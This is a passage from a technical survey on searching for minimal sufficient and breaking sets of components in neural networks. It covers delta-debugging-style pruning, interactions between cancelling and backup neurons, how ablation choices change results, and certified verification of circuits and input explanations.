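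If the set has more than 64 heads, CLAMP shrinks it using a method that closely resembles delta debugging. It splits the set into two halves and tries switching each half back on. If the symptoms persist in either case, it drops the half whose return leaves the highest probability, then splits the remaining set again. If the symptoms persist in neither case, it halves the size of the blocks. ddmin would drop the first block it can, whereas CLAMP tests a whole round of blocks in one batch and drops the best candidate.

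Before the blocks shrink to single heads, CLAMP switches to another procedure. It tests each head separately, then tries to drop all the heads that can be dropped individually, or the best half of them, or the best quarter, and so on down to one. It repeats this until no single head can be dropped, so a completed search gives a 1-minimal set of ablated heads.

For Wernicke's aphasia in Llama-2-7B-chat, the search collected 740 of the model's 1,024 heads and cut them to 276. For Broca's aphasia in GPT-2 XL, it cut 984 heads to 146. In each test, the model writes an answer of up to 180 tokens. Before removing any heads, the Llama search needs 1,024 answers for the ranking and 768 to collect the heads. CLAMP allows up to 15,000 more for the final pruning.

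Across 11 models, two tasks and three targets, the search worked in 54 of 66 cases. Seven of the 54 sets did not go through the full pruning, four of them because the search reached the limit on answers. A further round would have removed nothing from one of those four, the set of 276 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat.

The follow-up tests show that 1-minimality can mean little when the preserved behaviour is one piece of text. Restoring a typical head while the model read the prompt was enough to remove the symptoms, as expected of a minimal set, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were gibberish and only 13 per cent were normal speech. Removing a random direction from the model's activations undid 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions. The damaged models seem to be in a fragile state that almost any change disturbs, so a head can be necessary without having any particular connection to grammar or meaning.

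The sets also did not have the same effect on other prompts. Those for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia damaged the models' language in general, but produced their target condition in only one of 184 answers. Testing over many prompts might have found heads with a more consistent role, but each test would have taken many times as long.

Other recent studies of language models use the simpler searches described earlier:

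- *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) starts from a circuit of 21 neurons for grammatical agreement. It tries removing each neuron, drops the one that matters least, and does this three times, for 60 tests in all.
- *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) works back greedily from the output of a ten-layer transformer and drops the attention routes whose removal does little harm. The remaining circuits gave exactly correct answers 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent for the full networks. The paper describes them as sufficient without claiming that they are minimal.
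- *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* walks down a ranked list and masks a fixed number of additional neurons at each step until performance collapses.
- *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) learns a yes-or-no mask over attention heads by gradient descent. The masks select between 2.8 and 4.2 per cent of the heads in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

The gap may exist partly because DD-CAM's main way of reducing computation is hard to reproduce with attention heads. DD-CAM's components all sit in one layer near the end of the network, so each test reruns very little. Attention heads are spread over every layer, so a test has to rerun everything after the earliest head that changes. If the behaviour is a written answer, the test has to do this for each new token.

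Removing heads in groups can save tests even without splitting blocks. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ablate chosen groups of heads, measure how far performance falls, and infer which few heads best explain the measurements. In Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, removing as few as five of the heads found this way lowered scores on the chosen ability, such as mathematics, by up to 60 per cent. Scores on unrelated tasks stayed largely the same.

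This approach can use fewer tests than delta debugging because a measured score carries more information than a pass or a fail. Picking out five heads among 1,024 takes at least 44 yes-or-no tests in the worst case, but that limit doesn't apply to tests that return scores. The method assumes that only a few heads matter, and the usual way of solving for them also assumes that their effects roughly add up. Backup heads break the second assumption. The heads it finds form a breaking set, not a sufficient one.

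## How interactions and ablation choices change the answer

Two people can run the same search correctly on the same model and report different sets, because the effect of removing a component depends on which other components are still present, what replaces it, and which inputs the test uses.

### Units that cancel

Any search that removes one unit at a time fails on the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, described earlier, even though its first two units can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues use that pair as their counterexample, but for inputs from 0 to 1 the second and third units can also be removed together, because ReLU(x) equals x there and the first unit alone gives the right output.

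A block removal therefore succeeds if the block contains the second unit and exactly one of the others. With the units in their original order, delta debugging finds such a block at the first split, because splitting into either {1, 2} and {3} or {1} and {2, 3} puts the second unit in the larger block. If the order is 1, 3, 2 and the split is {1, 3} and {2}, removing either block fails. The complement-only search then tries removing single units, fails again and returns all three.

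Order matters even more in longer versions. With three cancelling pairs there are seven units, four that add x and three that subtract it, and the search can remove any block with equal numbers of each. In the order + − + − + − +, it removes the first four units, then the next two, and finishes after two tests. In the order + + + + − − −, it removes nothing if each split puts the larger blocks first. If the smaller blocks come first, the search removes one block of two that crosses the boundary, but then it can't reduce the remaining five units.

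Standard ddmin does not get stuck here because it also tests each block alone, and one adding unit is enough. Shuffling the units would probably also help, since 12 of the 21 possible pairs contain one adding and one subtracting unit. Shuffling is much less useful if a 1-minimal set has 20 components, of which 18 are necessary and two cancel each other. In that case, only one of the 190 possible pairs can be removed, and every larger block contains a necessary component.

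Testing the removal of every pair reliably finds pairs that cancel, but it takes k(k − 1)/2 tests for k components. That means 190 tests for 20 components and 541,320 for the 1,041 connections that Edge Pruning left in CodeLlama-13B. If contributions add up, only pairs with equal and opposite effects on the output can cancel, so recording the effect of each single removal can avoid most of these tests. Even testing every pair misses larger groups that cancel, such as three components that contribute 2, −1 and −1.

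### Neurons that back each other up

When components back each other up, a search can remove any one of them without changing the model's behaviour, but not the whole group. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* identifies four such neurons in each of two small Llama models and reports the effect of masking every combination of them. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as a number of equally likely options.

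| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The paper describes the final jump as up to five to six orders of magnitude, but the increases it reports are about 88,000-fold and 29,000-fold, or between four and five orders.

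Suppose a greedy search looks for a set of neurons to keep in the 1B model, and the test allows a perplexity of up to 25. The search can remove any three of the four neurons but not all four, so it keeps whichever neuron it tests last. Someone who runs the search once will report one essential neuron and three unnecessary ones, but reversing the order would change which neuron they report as essential.

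The number of neurons that remain depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 20, two neurons remain, and at 18 the search cannot remove any. At 23, the number also depends on the order in which the search tries to remove the neurons, which the paper numbers from 0 to 3. Trying them in the order 3, 2, 1, 0 leaves only neuron 0, while trying them in the order 0, 1, 2, 3 leaves neurons 2 and 3.

Backups may also differ in how well they compensate. In the 3B model, keeping only neuron 1, 2 or 3 of the four meets a perplexity limit of 20, but keeping only neuron 0 gives a perplexity of 30.2. All these measurements left the rest of the model intact. The four neurons might compensate for one another less well after a search has removed thousands of other components.

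### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues add a third type of gate, the ADDER, to the AND and OR patterns described earlier. The components of an ADDER contribute to a sum, so removing any one weakens the result without eliminating it. The type of gate can depend on the threshold. The four neurons in the 1B model behave like an OR at a threshold of 25, where any one of them is enough, but like an AND at 18, where all four are necessary. Perplexity rises gradually as the first three are removed, which looks more like an ADDER.

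Chen and colleagues compare two searches to tell AND, OR and ADDER gates apart. The first ablates connections in a normal run and keeps those the behaviour needs. It recovers every connection in an AND or ADDER gate, but a greedy version keeps only one from each OR gate. The second starts from a run on a corrupted input and restores normal activations wherever the output stays corrupted, so in effect it looks for a breaking set. It recovers every connection in an OR or ADDER gate, but a greedy version keeps only one from each AND gate.

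Connections that appear only in the first result count as AND, those only in the second as OR, and those in both as ADDER. If the two searches are not equally strict, one includes ADDER connections that the other leaves out, and the comparison mislabels them. Chen and colleagues therefore introduce a score for this misalignment.

Comparing the results of two greedy searches directly would cause errors even with matched thresholds. In the toy network (A1 AND A2) + (A3 OR A4), the first search might keep A1, A2 and A3, and the second A1, A3 and A4. A1 and A3 would then look like parts of an ADDER because they appear in both results.

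Chen and colleagues found that, in language models, OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often join routes with different functions that are all needed.

### Several sets for one behaviour

Even a tiny network can contain many circuits that pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible circuit on its own. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They also found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.

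The median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

The count of 85 probably overstates the number of different circuits, because it covers all sufficient circuits and can include the same circuit with and without an unnecessary connection. In the six-node XOR network described earlier, only five of the 16 sufficient sets were subset-minimal. But keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one explanation in these experiments.

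The same problem appears in language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in the prompt, predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and added a mixed control. They ran the search on three separately generated datasets for each of these five conditions.

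In the smallest model, 68 to 73 per cent of the connections recurred in all three circuits for the same condition, compared with only 21 to 27 per cent in the largest. Even so, a circuit's accuracy on test data from another dataset in the same condition averaged between 99 and 102 per cent of its accuracy on test data from its own dataset.

Circuits for rare and common words also differed in structure, but on average, a circuit's accuracy on the other conditions was within about three percentage points of its accuracy on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialization. The structural difference alone could suggest that the models use separate mechanisms for rare and common words. When the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, their method found circuits that differed in both function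 and structure, so it can detect a real difference.

One part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. When they started with the core common to all five conditions and added connections described as specific to one frequency band, accuracy rose almost as much on other bands as on that one. But in every model, the gain equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so the added connections seem to have included everything outside the core. Many of those connections occur in several bands.

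ACDC doesn't guarantee minimal circuits, so some of the variation may come from unnecessary connections. The study shows that different ACDC circuits can perform equally well, but it doesn't count the minimal sets in each model.

### What replaces a removed component

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

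- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
- what value to substitute
- which token positions to change
- whether to remove normal activations or restore them in a corrupted run
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Miller and colleagues list options for each ablation choice, which together allow 384 combinations, though some may make little sense. The seven earlier studies they compared all used different combinations. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

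If a component outputs 5 on every input, zero ablation may break the behaviour, in which case the search keeps the component. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which is also 5, so the behaviour doesn't change and the search discards the component.

Ablating components instead of connections can make an even larger difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core of the largest Pythia model both ways. With only the selected connections intact, the model was right about 12 per cent of the time. When every component with at least one selected connection kept all its outgoing connections, accuracy rose to about 97 per cent. The core would therefore count as nearly sufficient only under the second test.

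The metric matters as well. Studies of the task with two named people often measure how much of the gap between the two names' logits a circuit recovers:

(F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect) × 100,

where F is the ablated model's logit and M the full model's. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 10 and "John" 6, and the circuit gives them 5 and 1. The circuit recovers 100 per cent of the gap. But if it also gives "the" a logit of 8, it will predict "the", and so fail a test of the top word.

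Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a substitute value does damage. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state it never reached in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant that gives the lowest average loss over a dataset, which they search for by gradient descent. In theory, no substitute chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average.

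Li and Janson compared ablation methods on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the other three methods therefore came from the substitute value, not from losing the component. With the same threshold, a search can remove more components under optimal ablation, and Li and Janson report smaller circuits with lower loss.

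With this method, each kept set has its own best constants, so an exact search would have to refit them for every test. The method also needs varied inputs. With a single input, the best constant is the component's own activation on that input, so every component would look unnecessary.

Later work confirms that results depend heavily on the ablation method. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with resample ablation, under which average accuracy ranged from 42 to 96 per cent across the five models. Under mean ablation, it ranged from 14 to 68 per cent, and under zero ablation, the three largest models fell to near chance.

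The settings of a gradient ranking can have as large an effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a range of years. Two of them differed only in the substitute value and in how they combined scores across inputs. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common, but they disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs respectively.

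### Noise near the threshold

A test on a sample of inputs estimates an average, and the estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured the exact effect of ablating each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean, and for gradient estimates of the same effects it often exceeded the mean.

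Suppose removing a component causes a true average loss of 0.19, the limit is 0.20, and the standard deviation across inputs is half the mean. The removal should pass, but with 100 inputs the standard error is 0.0095, so it would fail in about 15 per cent of samples. The failure rate is about 30 per cent with 25 inputs and almost zero with 1,000.

A search usually tests every kept set on the same inputs, so rerunning it gives the same answer and does not reveal sampling error. It also tends to accept removals that look harmless only by luck. A removal with a true loss of 0.21 will pass on about 17 per cent of samples of 100 inputs. With 20 such candidates and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 98 per cent. The loss measured during the search therefore tends to understate the loss on new inputs.

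One wrong decision can also change the decisions that follow. With a perplexity limit of 23, the search on the 1B Llama model kept only neuron 0, because perplexity was 22.7 after the last removal. If the sample had given a perplexity 2 per cent higher, the search would have rejected that removal and kept neurons 0 and 1.

A fixed perplexity limit that suits one dataset may not suit another. The full 1B model has a perplexity of 17.7 on Wikipedia articles and 21.2 on a collection of web pages, so it would pass a limit of 20 on the first and fail it on the second. Setting the limit relative to the full model's perplexity on the same inputs avoids this problem.

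### Checks on a found set

The table gives the cost of five checks on a set of 20 components, found among 2,048 by a single greedy pass.

| Check | Problem it can reveal | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Try removing every pair | Pairs that cancel | 190 |
| Search in ten more random orders | Backups and other alternative sets | 20,480 |
| Test on held-out inputs | A set that fits only its sample | 1 |
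| Test 100 random sets of 20 | A test that is too easy | 100 |
| Search on 100 resampled datasets | Components chosen by chance | 204,800 |

Repeating the search in random orders is a good way to find backups. In the 1B Llama model with a limit of 25, each of the four neurons is equally likely to survive, and it takes just over eight random orders on average for all four to survive at least once. Because each neuron survives in only about a quarter of the runs, a majority vote would probably discard all four and destroy the model, so the combined set needs its own test. In the Pythia study, however, a majority vote over the three datasets raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

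Testing on new inputs takes little compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues generated 1,500 sequences for each condition and dataset. They used 1,050 for the search, 225 to choose the threshold, and the last 225 only for the final test. If a circuit gets 90 per cent of 225 examples right, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

The same researchers compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and all 75 circuits beat every random set. This rules out the possibility that almost any set would pass the test, but the comparison is weak because the random connections did not have to form a working route through the model. Random sets drawn from the same layers, or from other highly ranked components, would be harder to beat.

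Repeating the search on resampled data takes the most compute. The Pythia project used about 736 GPU hours, or roughly ten per circuit. At that rate, 100 repeats for a single condition would take about 1,000 GPU hours.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend at least 100 such repeats. For each pair of circuits, they divide the number of connections the two share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this ratio averages at least 0.8. Across three models and three tasks, their own average was 0.56 when they resampled one dataset and 0.79 when they generated new ones. Two new datasets should vary about as much as two resampled ones of the same size, so the 0.56 may overstate the instability.

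Two sets with low overlap can both be sufficient. If two sufficient sets of ten components differ only in which of two backups they include, their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. If they differ in two such choices, it is 8/12, or 0.67, which is below the suggested minimum.

Running each set on the inputs from the other searches helps to distinguish alternative sufficient sets from sets that are not sufficient. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the same condition had an average overlap of 0.385 but worked on one another's data, so they are alternatives. In the resampling study, the circuits' outputs differed from the full model's on an average of 44 per cent of inputs, so many of the circuits were probably not sufficient.

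## Certified tests and smallest possible sets

A set that passes a test on sampled inputs can still fail on an image that looks identical to one of them. Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a region containing infinitely many inputs, and require a proof that the kept set stays close to the full model throughout that region. A neural network verifier produces this proof, and DelBugV helps to debug programs of this kind. These certified tests are thousands of times slower than ordinary ones. Under one condition they are monotone, which lets a search prove that no smaller set would pass.

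### Robustness to inputs and to ablation values

Let Z be the region of images that differ from an image x by at most ε in every pixel. Let f_S(z | a) be the model's output on input z when it keeps the components in S and sets the removed components to a. As before, k is the class of interest and δ is the tolerance on its logit.

A set S is **input-robust** if, for a fixed choice of a such as all zeros,

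|f_S(z | a)_k − f(z)_k| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

An ordinary logit test checks this only at x, or at a few such images.

Patching is another word for ablation, and **patching robustness** varies the ablation values instead of the input. The kept set runs on x, while the removed components take the activations they would have on some other input z′ from a region Z′. If h(z′) is the list of those activations, S is patching-robust when

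|f_S(x | h(z′))_k − f(x)_k| ≤ δ for every z′ in Z′.

This is resample ablation in which any input in a region can be the substitute. Both definitions extend to several images by requiring the condition to hold around each image.

### One network for the verifier

Most verifiers try to prove that no allowed input gives a forbidden output by bounding the values each neuron can take, layer by layer. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output of a neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂ must lie between 0 and 3. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem, for instance into one case where a ReLU unit is on and another where it is off, and bounds each case separately.

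Both robustness conditions compare two networks, but a verifier accepts only one, so Hadad and colleagues join the original network and a copy into a single network that feeds both the same input. In the copy, they fix the removed components at a. For ten digits, the joined network has 20 outputs, ten from the full model and ten from the kept set. For each digit k, outputs k and k + 10 must not differ by more than δ.

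Joining the networks also allows tighter proofs. Suppose both logits range from 3 to 7 over the region but always rise and fall together. Bounding each network separately would prove only that the logits differ by at most 4. A verifier that expresses both logits in terms of their shared input can prove that the difference is much smaller.

To test patching robustness, the full network runs on z′ and the copy runs on x. Extra connections feed the copy the full network's activations for the components removed from the copy. The full model's logit on x is already known, so the verifier only has to bound the copy's logit. Testing both properties at once requires three networks: one on z′ to supply the ablation values, one on z to supply the reference logits, and the kept set, also on z.

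### When the combined test is monotone

The combined test requires

|f_S(z | h(z′))_k − f(z)_k| ≤ δ for every z in Z and every z′ in Z′.

Passing the two tests separately does not guarantee passing the combined test, because the combined test lets the input and the ablation values change at once. Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test is monotone if Z′ contains Z and the activations reachable from Z′ are closed under concatenation. Closure means that if one input in Z′ produces certain activations in some components, and a second input produces certain activations in other components, then a single input in Z′ produces all of those activations.

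Suppose S passes, and we add a component c. We run the larger set on an input z, with ablation values a for everything still removed, and c computes some value v. If we now remove c and fix it at v, nothing else in the network changes, so the output is the same. This is a run of S with the ablation values a and v. If some input in Z′ produces a and v together, the test of S has already covered this run, so the output is within δ. The larger set therefore passes, and adding components one at a time extends the result to any set that contains S.

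Closure guarantees that such an input exists. The kept components after the first layer receive a mixture of activations, some from z and some from z′. By closure, a single input in Z′ produces the same mixture, so whatever the next layer computes from it is also reachable. In particular, v is reachable, so by closure it can be combined with a. The published proof omits this step and gives the kept components the values they have in the full network on z, which is wrong when a removed component feeds into them. The theorem still holds by the closure argument above.

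Without closure it can fail. One example is the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, where both regions are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the test requires an exact match. If we keep only the third unit, the two ReLU units both take the value z′ and cancel, so the output is z and the test passes. If we add the first unit back, the output becomes z − z′ + z and the test fails. Closure doesn't hold because the two ReLU units can never have different values.

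### How often real layers meet the condition

Within one layer, closure requires the components to vary independently. Two neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ violate this requirement if the pixels x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The second neuron can output 1, but it must output 0 whenever the first outputs 2, because both pixels are then 1.

Closure almost never holds when the components span successive layers, because the activations of the first layer determine those of the second. It would require every second-layer activation to be possible alongside every set of first-layer activations, so each second-layer neuron would have to be constant over the region. The digit network's 31 components are the neurons in its two hidden layers and its ten outputs, so closure would require the logits to be identical for every image in Z′. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the network on which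 Hadad and colleagues test it, and a single greedy pass there may not end in a subset-minimal set.

A stricter test would make the argument work. It would give each component an interval containing every value the component can output when the components before it take any values in their own intervals. Removed components could then take any values in their intervals, independently of one another, without pushing a kept component out of its interval. But intervals usually widen from layer to layer, so fewer small sets would pass.

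For the last feature maps of ResNet-50, this stricter test wouldn't need a verifier. Each map's average could vary between zero and the highest value it reaches on a dataset that includes the image. For each rival class, the worst case sets every removed map to whichever end of its interval most reduces the predicted class's lead over that rival, and a simple sum gives the lead that remains. One greedy pass with this test would end in a subset-minimal set, which DD-CAM's single pass on the same layer can't guarantee.

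### Smallest sets from breaking sets

A monotone test links the two kinds of search this report has so far treated separately, because under such a test a set is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one component with every breaking set.

To see why, suppose S passes but shares nothing with some breaking set B. Then S lies inside N ∖ B, which fails by definition, but under a monotone test any set that contains a passing set also passes. Now suppose S fails. Then N ∖ S is a breaking set, since removing it leaves only S, and S shares nothing with it.

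A hitting set of the breaking sets shares at least one feature with each of them. A smallest such set is therefore a smallest sufficient set. Conversely, a smallest hitting set of all the sufficient sets is a smallest breaking set.

The hitting-set search that Hadad and colleagues compared with greedy pruning relies on this. It starts with t = 1:

1. Test the removal of every group of t components that doesn't contain a known breaking set, and record each group whose removal fails.
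2. Compute a smallest set that meets every recorded group.
3. Test that set. If it passes, return it. Otherwise raise t by one and go back to step 1.

Step 2 is NP-complete in general, but it doesn't involve running the model, and existing solvers are often fast in practice.

Consider four components, where the behaviour needs A together with either B alone or both C and D. The search tests these removals:

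| t | Removed | Kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D | fail |
| 1 | B | A, C, D | pass |
| 1 | C | A, B, D | pass |
| 1 | D | A, B, C | pass |
| 2 | B, C | A, D | fail |
| 2 | B, D | A, C | fail |
| 2 | C, D | A, B | pass |

After the first four tests, {A} is the only known breaking set, so the smallest hitting set is also {A}, which fails the test. Testing pairs then adds the breaking sets {B, C} and {B, D}. The smallest set that includes a feature from all three is {A, B}. It passes, so it is the smallest possible passing set. A greedy pass that tried removing B first would have ended with {A, C, D}.

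If the search stops early, it still gives a lower bound on the size of a sufficient set. A sufficient set must share a component with every breaking set, including those found so far, so it can't be smaller than the current hitting set. After the single removals, at least one component is needed, and after the pairs, at least two. If a greedy search has found a sufficient set whose size equals this lower bound, that set is a smallest one, even if the hitting set itself isn't sufficient.

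The bound is weak when components have many backups. If any one of four neurons is enough to preserve the behaviour, the only breaking set among them is all four. A search that stops at groups of three finds no breaking set and gives a lower bound of zero.

Timeouts can also make the bound wrong. During pruning, the search can safely treat an unfinished proof as a failure, because it then keeps a component it might have removed. But it should record a group as breaking only when there is a genuine counterexample for that group's removal. If it also records groups for which the verifier ran out of time, the hitting set may grow too large and rule out a set that actually passes.

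### What certification changed in practice

Hadad and colleagues compared ordinary and certified greedy pruning on four small vision networks. Three classify digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, helps steer an aircraft on the ground and outputs a number instead of a class. The components are the 31 neurons of the digit network and the 72, 48 and 8 convolutional filters of the other three. Each search used three test images and zero ablation. The table gives averages for input robustness, and the certified sets are all robust by construction.

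| Network | Sampled: size | Sampled: seconds | Sampled: robust | Certified: size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 0.3 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 0.2 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 0.1 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 0.01 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 |

On MNIST, certified sets were about three neurons larger than sampled sets and took roughly 2,000 times as long to find. The certified set usually omitted at least one neuron from the sampled set. In a separate comparison at the same radius, it left out an average of 0.8 of the sampled set's neurons and included 4.1 others.

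The number of neurons that certification adds depends heavily on what the proof has to cover. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05, the certified sets grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, and none of the sampled sets was robust. With ε at 0.01 but a test that preserves half of the winning digit's lead, certification increased the average set size from 5.2 neurons to 12.0.

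The sampled searches were a weak baseline because each tested only the three images themselves. A fairer comparison would also test altered images from the region, chosen by a gradient attack to push the two logits apart. Another option that needs little computation would be to prune with a tighter tolerance than necessary and certify only the final set, which would take one proof per image instead of one for each component on each image.

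Some certified sets may also be larger than necessary. Pruning the CIFAR-10 network took an average of 41 seconds for each of its 72 filters, and the verifier's splitting stage had a limit of 45 seconds per query. Many queries may have timed out, in which case the search kept the filter without evidence that it was needed.

For patching robustness, the comparison was with ordinary zero and mean ablation at x.

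| Network | Zero: size | Zero: robust | Mean: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58% | 19.2 | 56% | 17.0 | 715 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46% | 64.1 | 33% | 65.6 | 5,409 |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38% | 33.4 | 41% | 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57% | 5.4 | 63% | 5.4 | 176 |

The robustness figures leave out cases where the final check timed out, which was 31 per cent of them on CIFAR-10.

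The certified MNIST sets are smaller than the others, even though they pass a test over a whole region, because that region is a small neighbourhood of x. A removed neuron takes the value it has on an almost identical image, so it still carries nearly all its information about x. The test becomes easier as the region shrinks, and at a radius of zero even the empty set would pass. The MNIST sets averaged 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. At small radii, the test therefore identifies neurons where a slight change would disturb the output, but it gives little evidence that the kept neurons could produce the answer without the rest.

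The same problem probably explains the empty circuit that Hadad and colleagues had to exclude from their comparison of search methods. They used the combined test, with radii of 0.01 for the inputs and 0.012 for the ablation values. In some runs the greedy set was the same size as the lower bound, and in some the hitting set passed the test, but they don't report how often either happened. If the test had been monotone, these sets would be the smallest possible.

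No circuit was smaller than its bound, which is consistent with a monotone test but is weak evidence for one. A better check, which would need no further proofs, is to compare every greedy set with every breaking set found for the same image. If any such pair has no neuron in common, the test isn't monotone.

### Proving input explanations on a smaller network

Input features such as pixels can vary independently, unlike neurons in successive layers, so monotonicity needs no extra condition. Suppose we fix some pixels of an image, let every other pixel change by up to ε, and require the predicted class to stay the same. Fixing one more pixel leaves fewer images to check, so it can't make a passing test fail. One greedy sweep therefore ends in a subset-minimal set of pixels, provided the verifier settles every query.

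The difficulty is that each of the 784 pixels in a digit image needs its own proof. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, make most of these proofs faster by running them on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave alike and widen the output into a range for each class, large enough to include the original network's output. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the fixed pixels are sufficient for the original network too.

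In one of their examples, a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two classes predicts class 2. Inputs that aren't fixed may take any value from 0 to 1.

| Fixed inputs | Hidden neurons | Class 1 | Class 2 | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | all separate | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | proved |
| 2 and 3 | all merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | proved |
| 3 | all merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
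| 3 | first two merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | proved |

Merging all three neurons is accurate enough to show that input 1 can vary. With only input 3 fixed, the ranges overlap, but the merging may have caused the overlap. The method then takes the input that seems to change the class and runs it through the original network. If the class changes there, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again, as in the last row.

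In the experiments, Bassan and colleagues started with a tenth of the neurons and added another tenth at each refinement. If the search ends with the original network, it reaches the same set as a greedy pass on that network. Users can stop early and still have a sufficient set.

The average time fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 on GTSRB. The speedup matters more when time is limited. With 100 seconds per MNIST image, the method reduced the explanation to 204 pixels, while the standard search reduced it only to 409.

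Bassan and colleagues also checked sets from two methods that don't use proofs. Anchors, which tests randomly altered inputs, gave a sufficient set for 25 per cent of the MNIST images, 3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and 17 per cent of the traffic signs. The figures for the sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues were 22, 0 and 6 per cent. That method has a different criterion, which is a confident prediction when the other pixels are completely masked. Its failures show that a set can meet this criterion even though some small change to the other pixels would alter the prediction.

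A certified explanation has the opposite weakness, because the pixels outside it may change only within a small radius, 0.01 on MNIST, which leaves the rest of the digit clearly visible. The size of the set depends on this radius. In a separate trial, it fell from 219 pixels at a radius of 0.012 to 59 at 0.007. A proof that 59 pixels are sufficient at that radius doesn't show that the network could recognise the digit from those pixels alone.

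### What verifiers can handle

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so the number of tests is no longer a good guide to the total time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes large networks among its problems, such as VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 138 million parameters. However, the easiest VGG-16 problems change only one pixel of an image, and a problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that any verifier can solve it.

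Transformers are much harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers had two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-2 Small has about 1,600 times as many parameters. The vision transformers classified only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their designers had replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with a simpler operation. The competition's language problems involve verifying only a small classifier with 128 hidden units, not a transformer. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input.

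In 2026 Hadad and colleagues described verifying moderately large convolutional networks as routine and verifying transformers as a major remaining challenge. The verifier they used, α,β-CROWN, won the 2025 competition. Certifying a circuit is harder than certifying a prediction, because the verifier has to handle two or three joined copies of the network and the search needs a proof for every component. Even at the digit network's speed of about 20 seconds per proof, a greedy pass over GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections would take a week.

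A bug in the verifier can also produce a false proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe one set of problems in which every network has a hidden counterexample, so any verifier that reports a proof for one of them must have a bug. The competition gives ten points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

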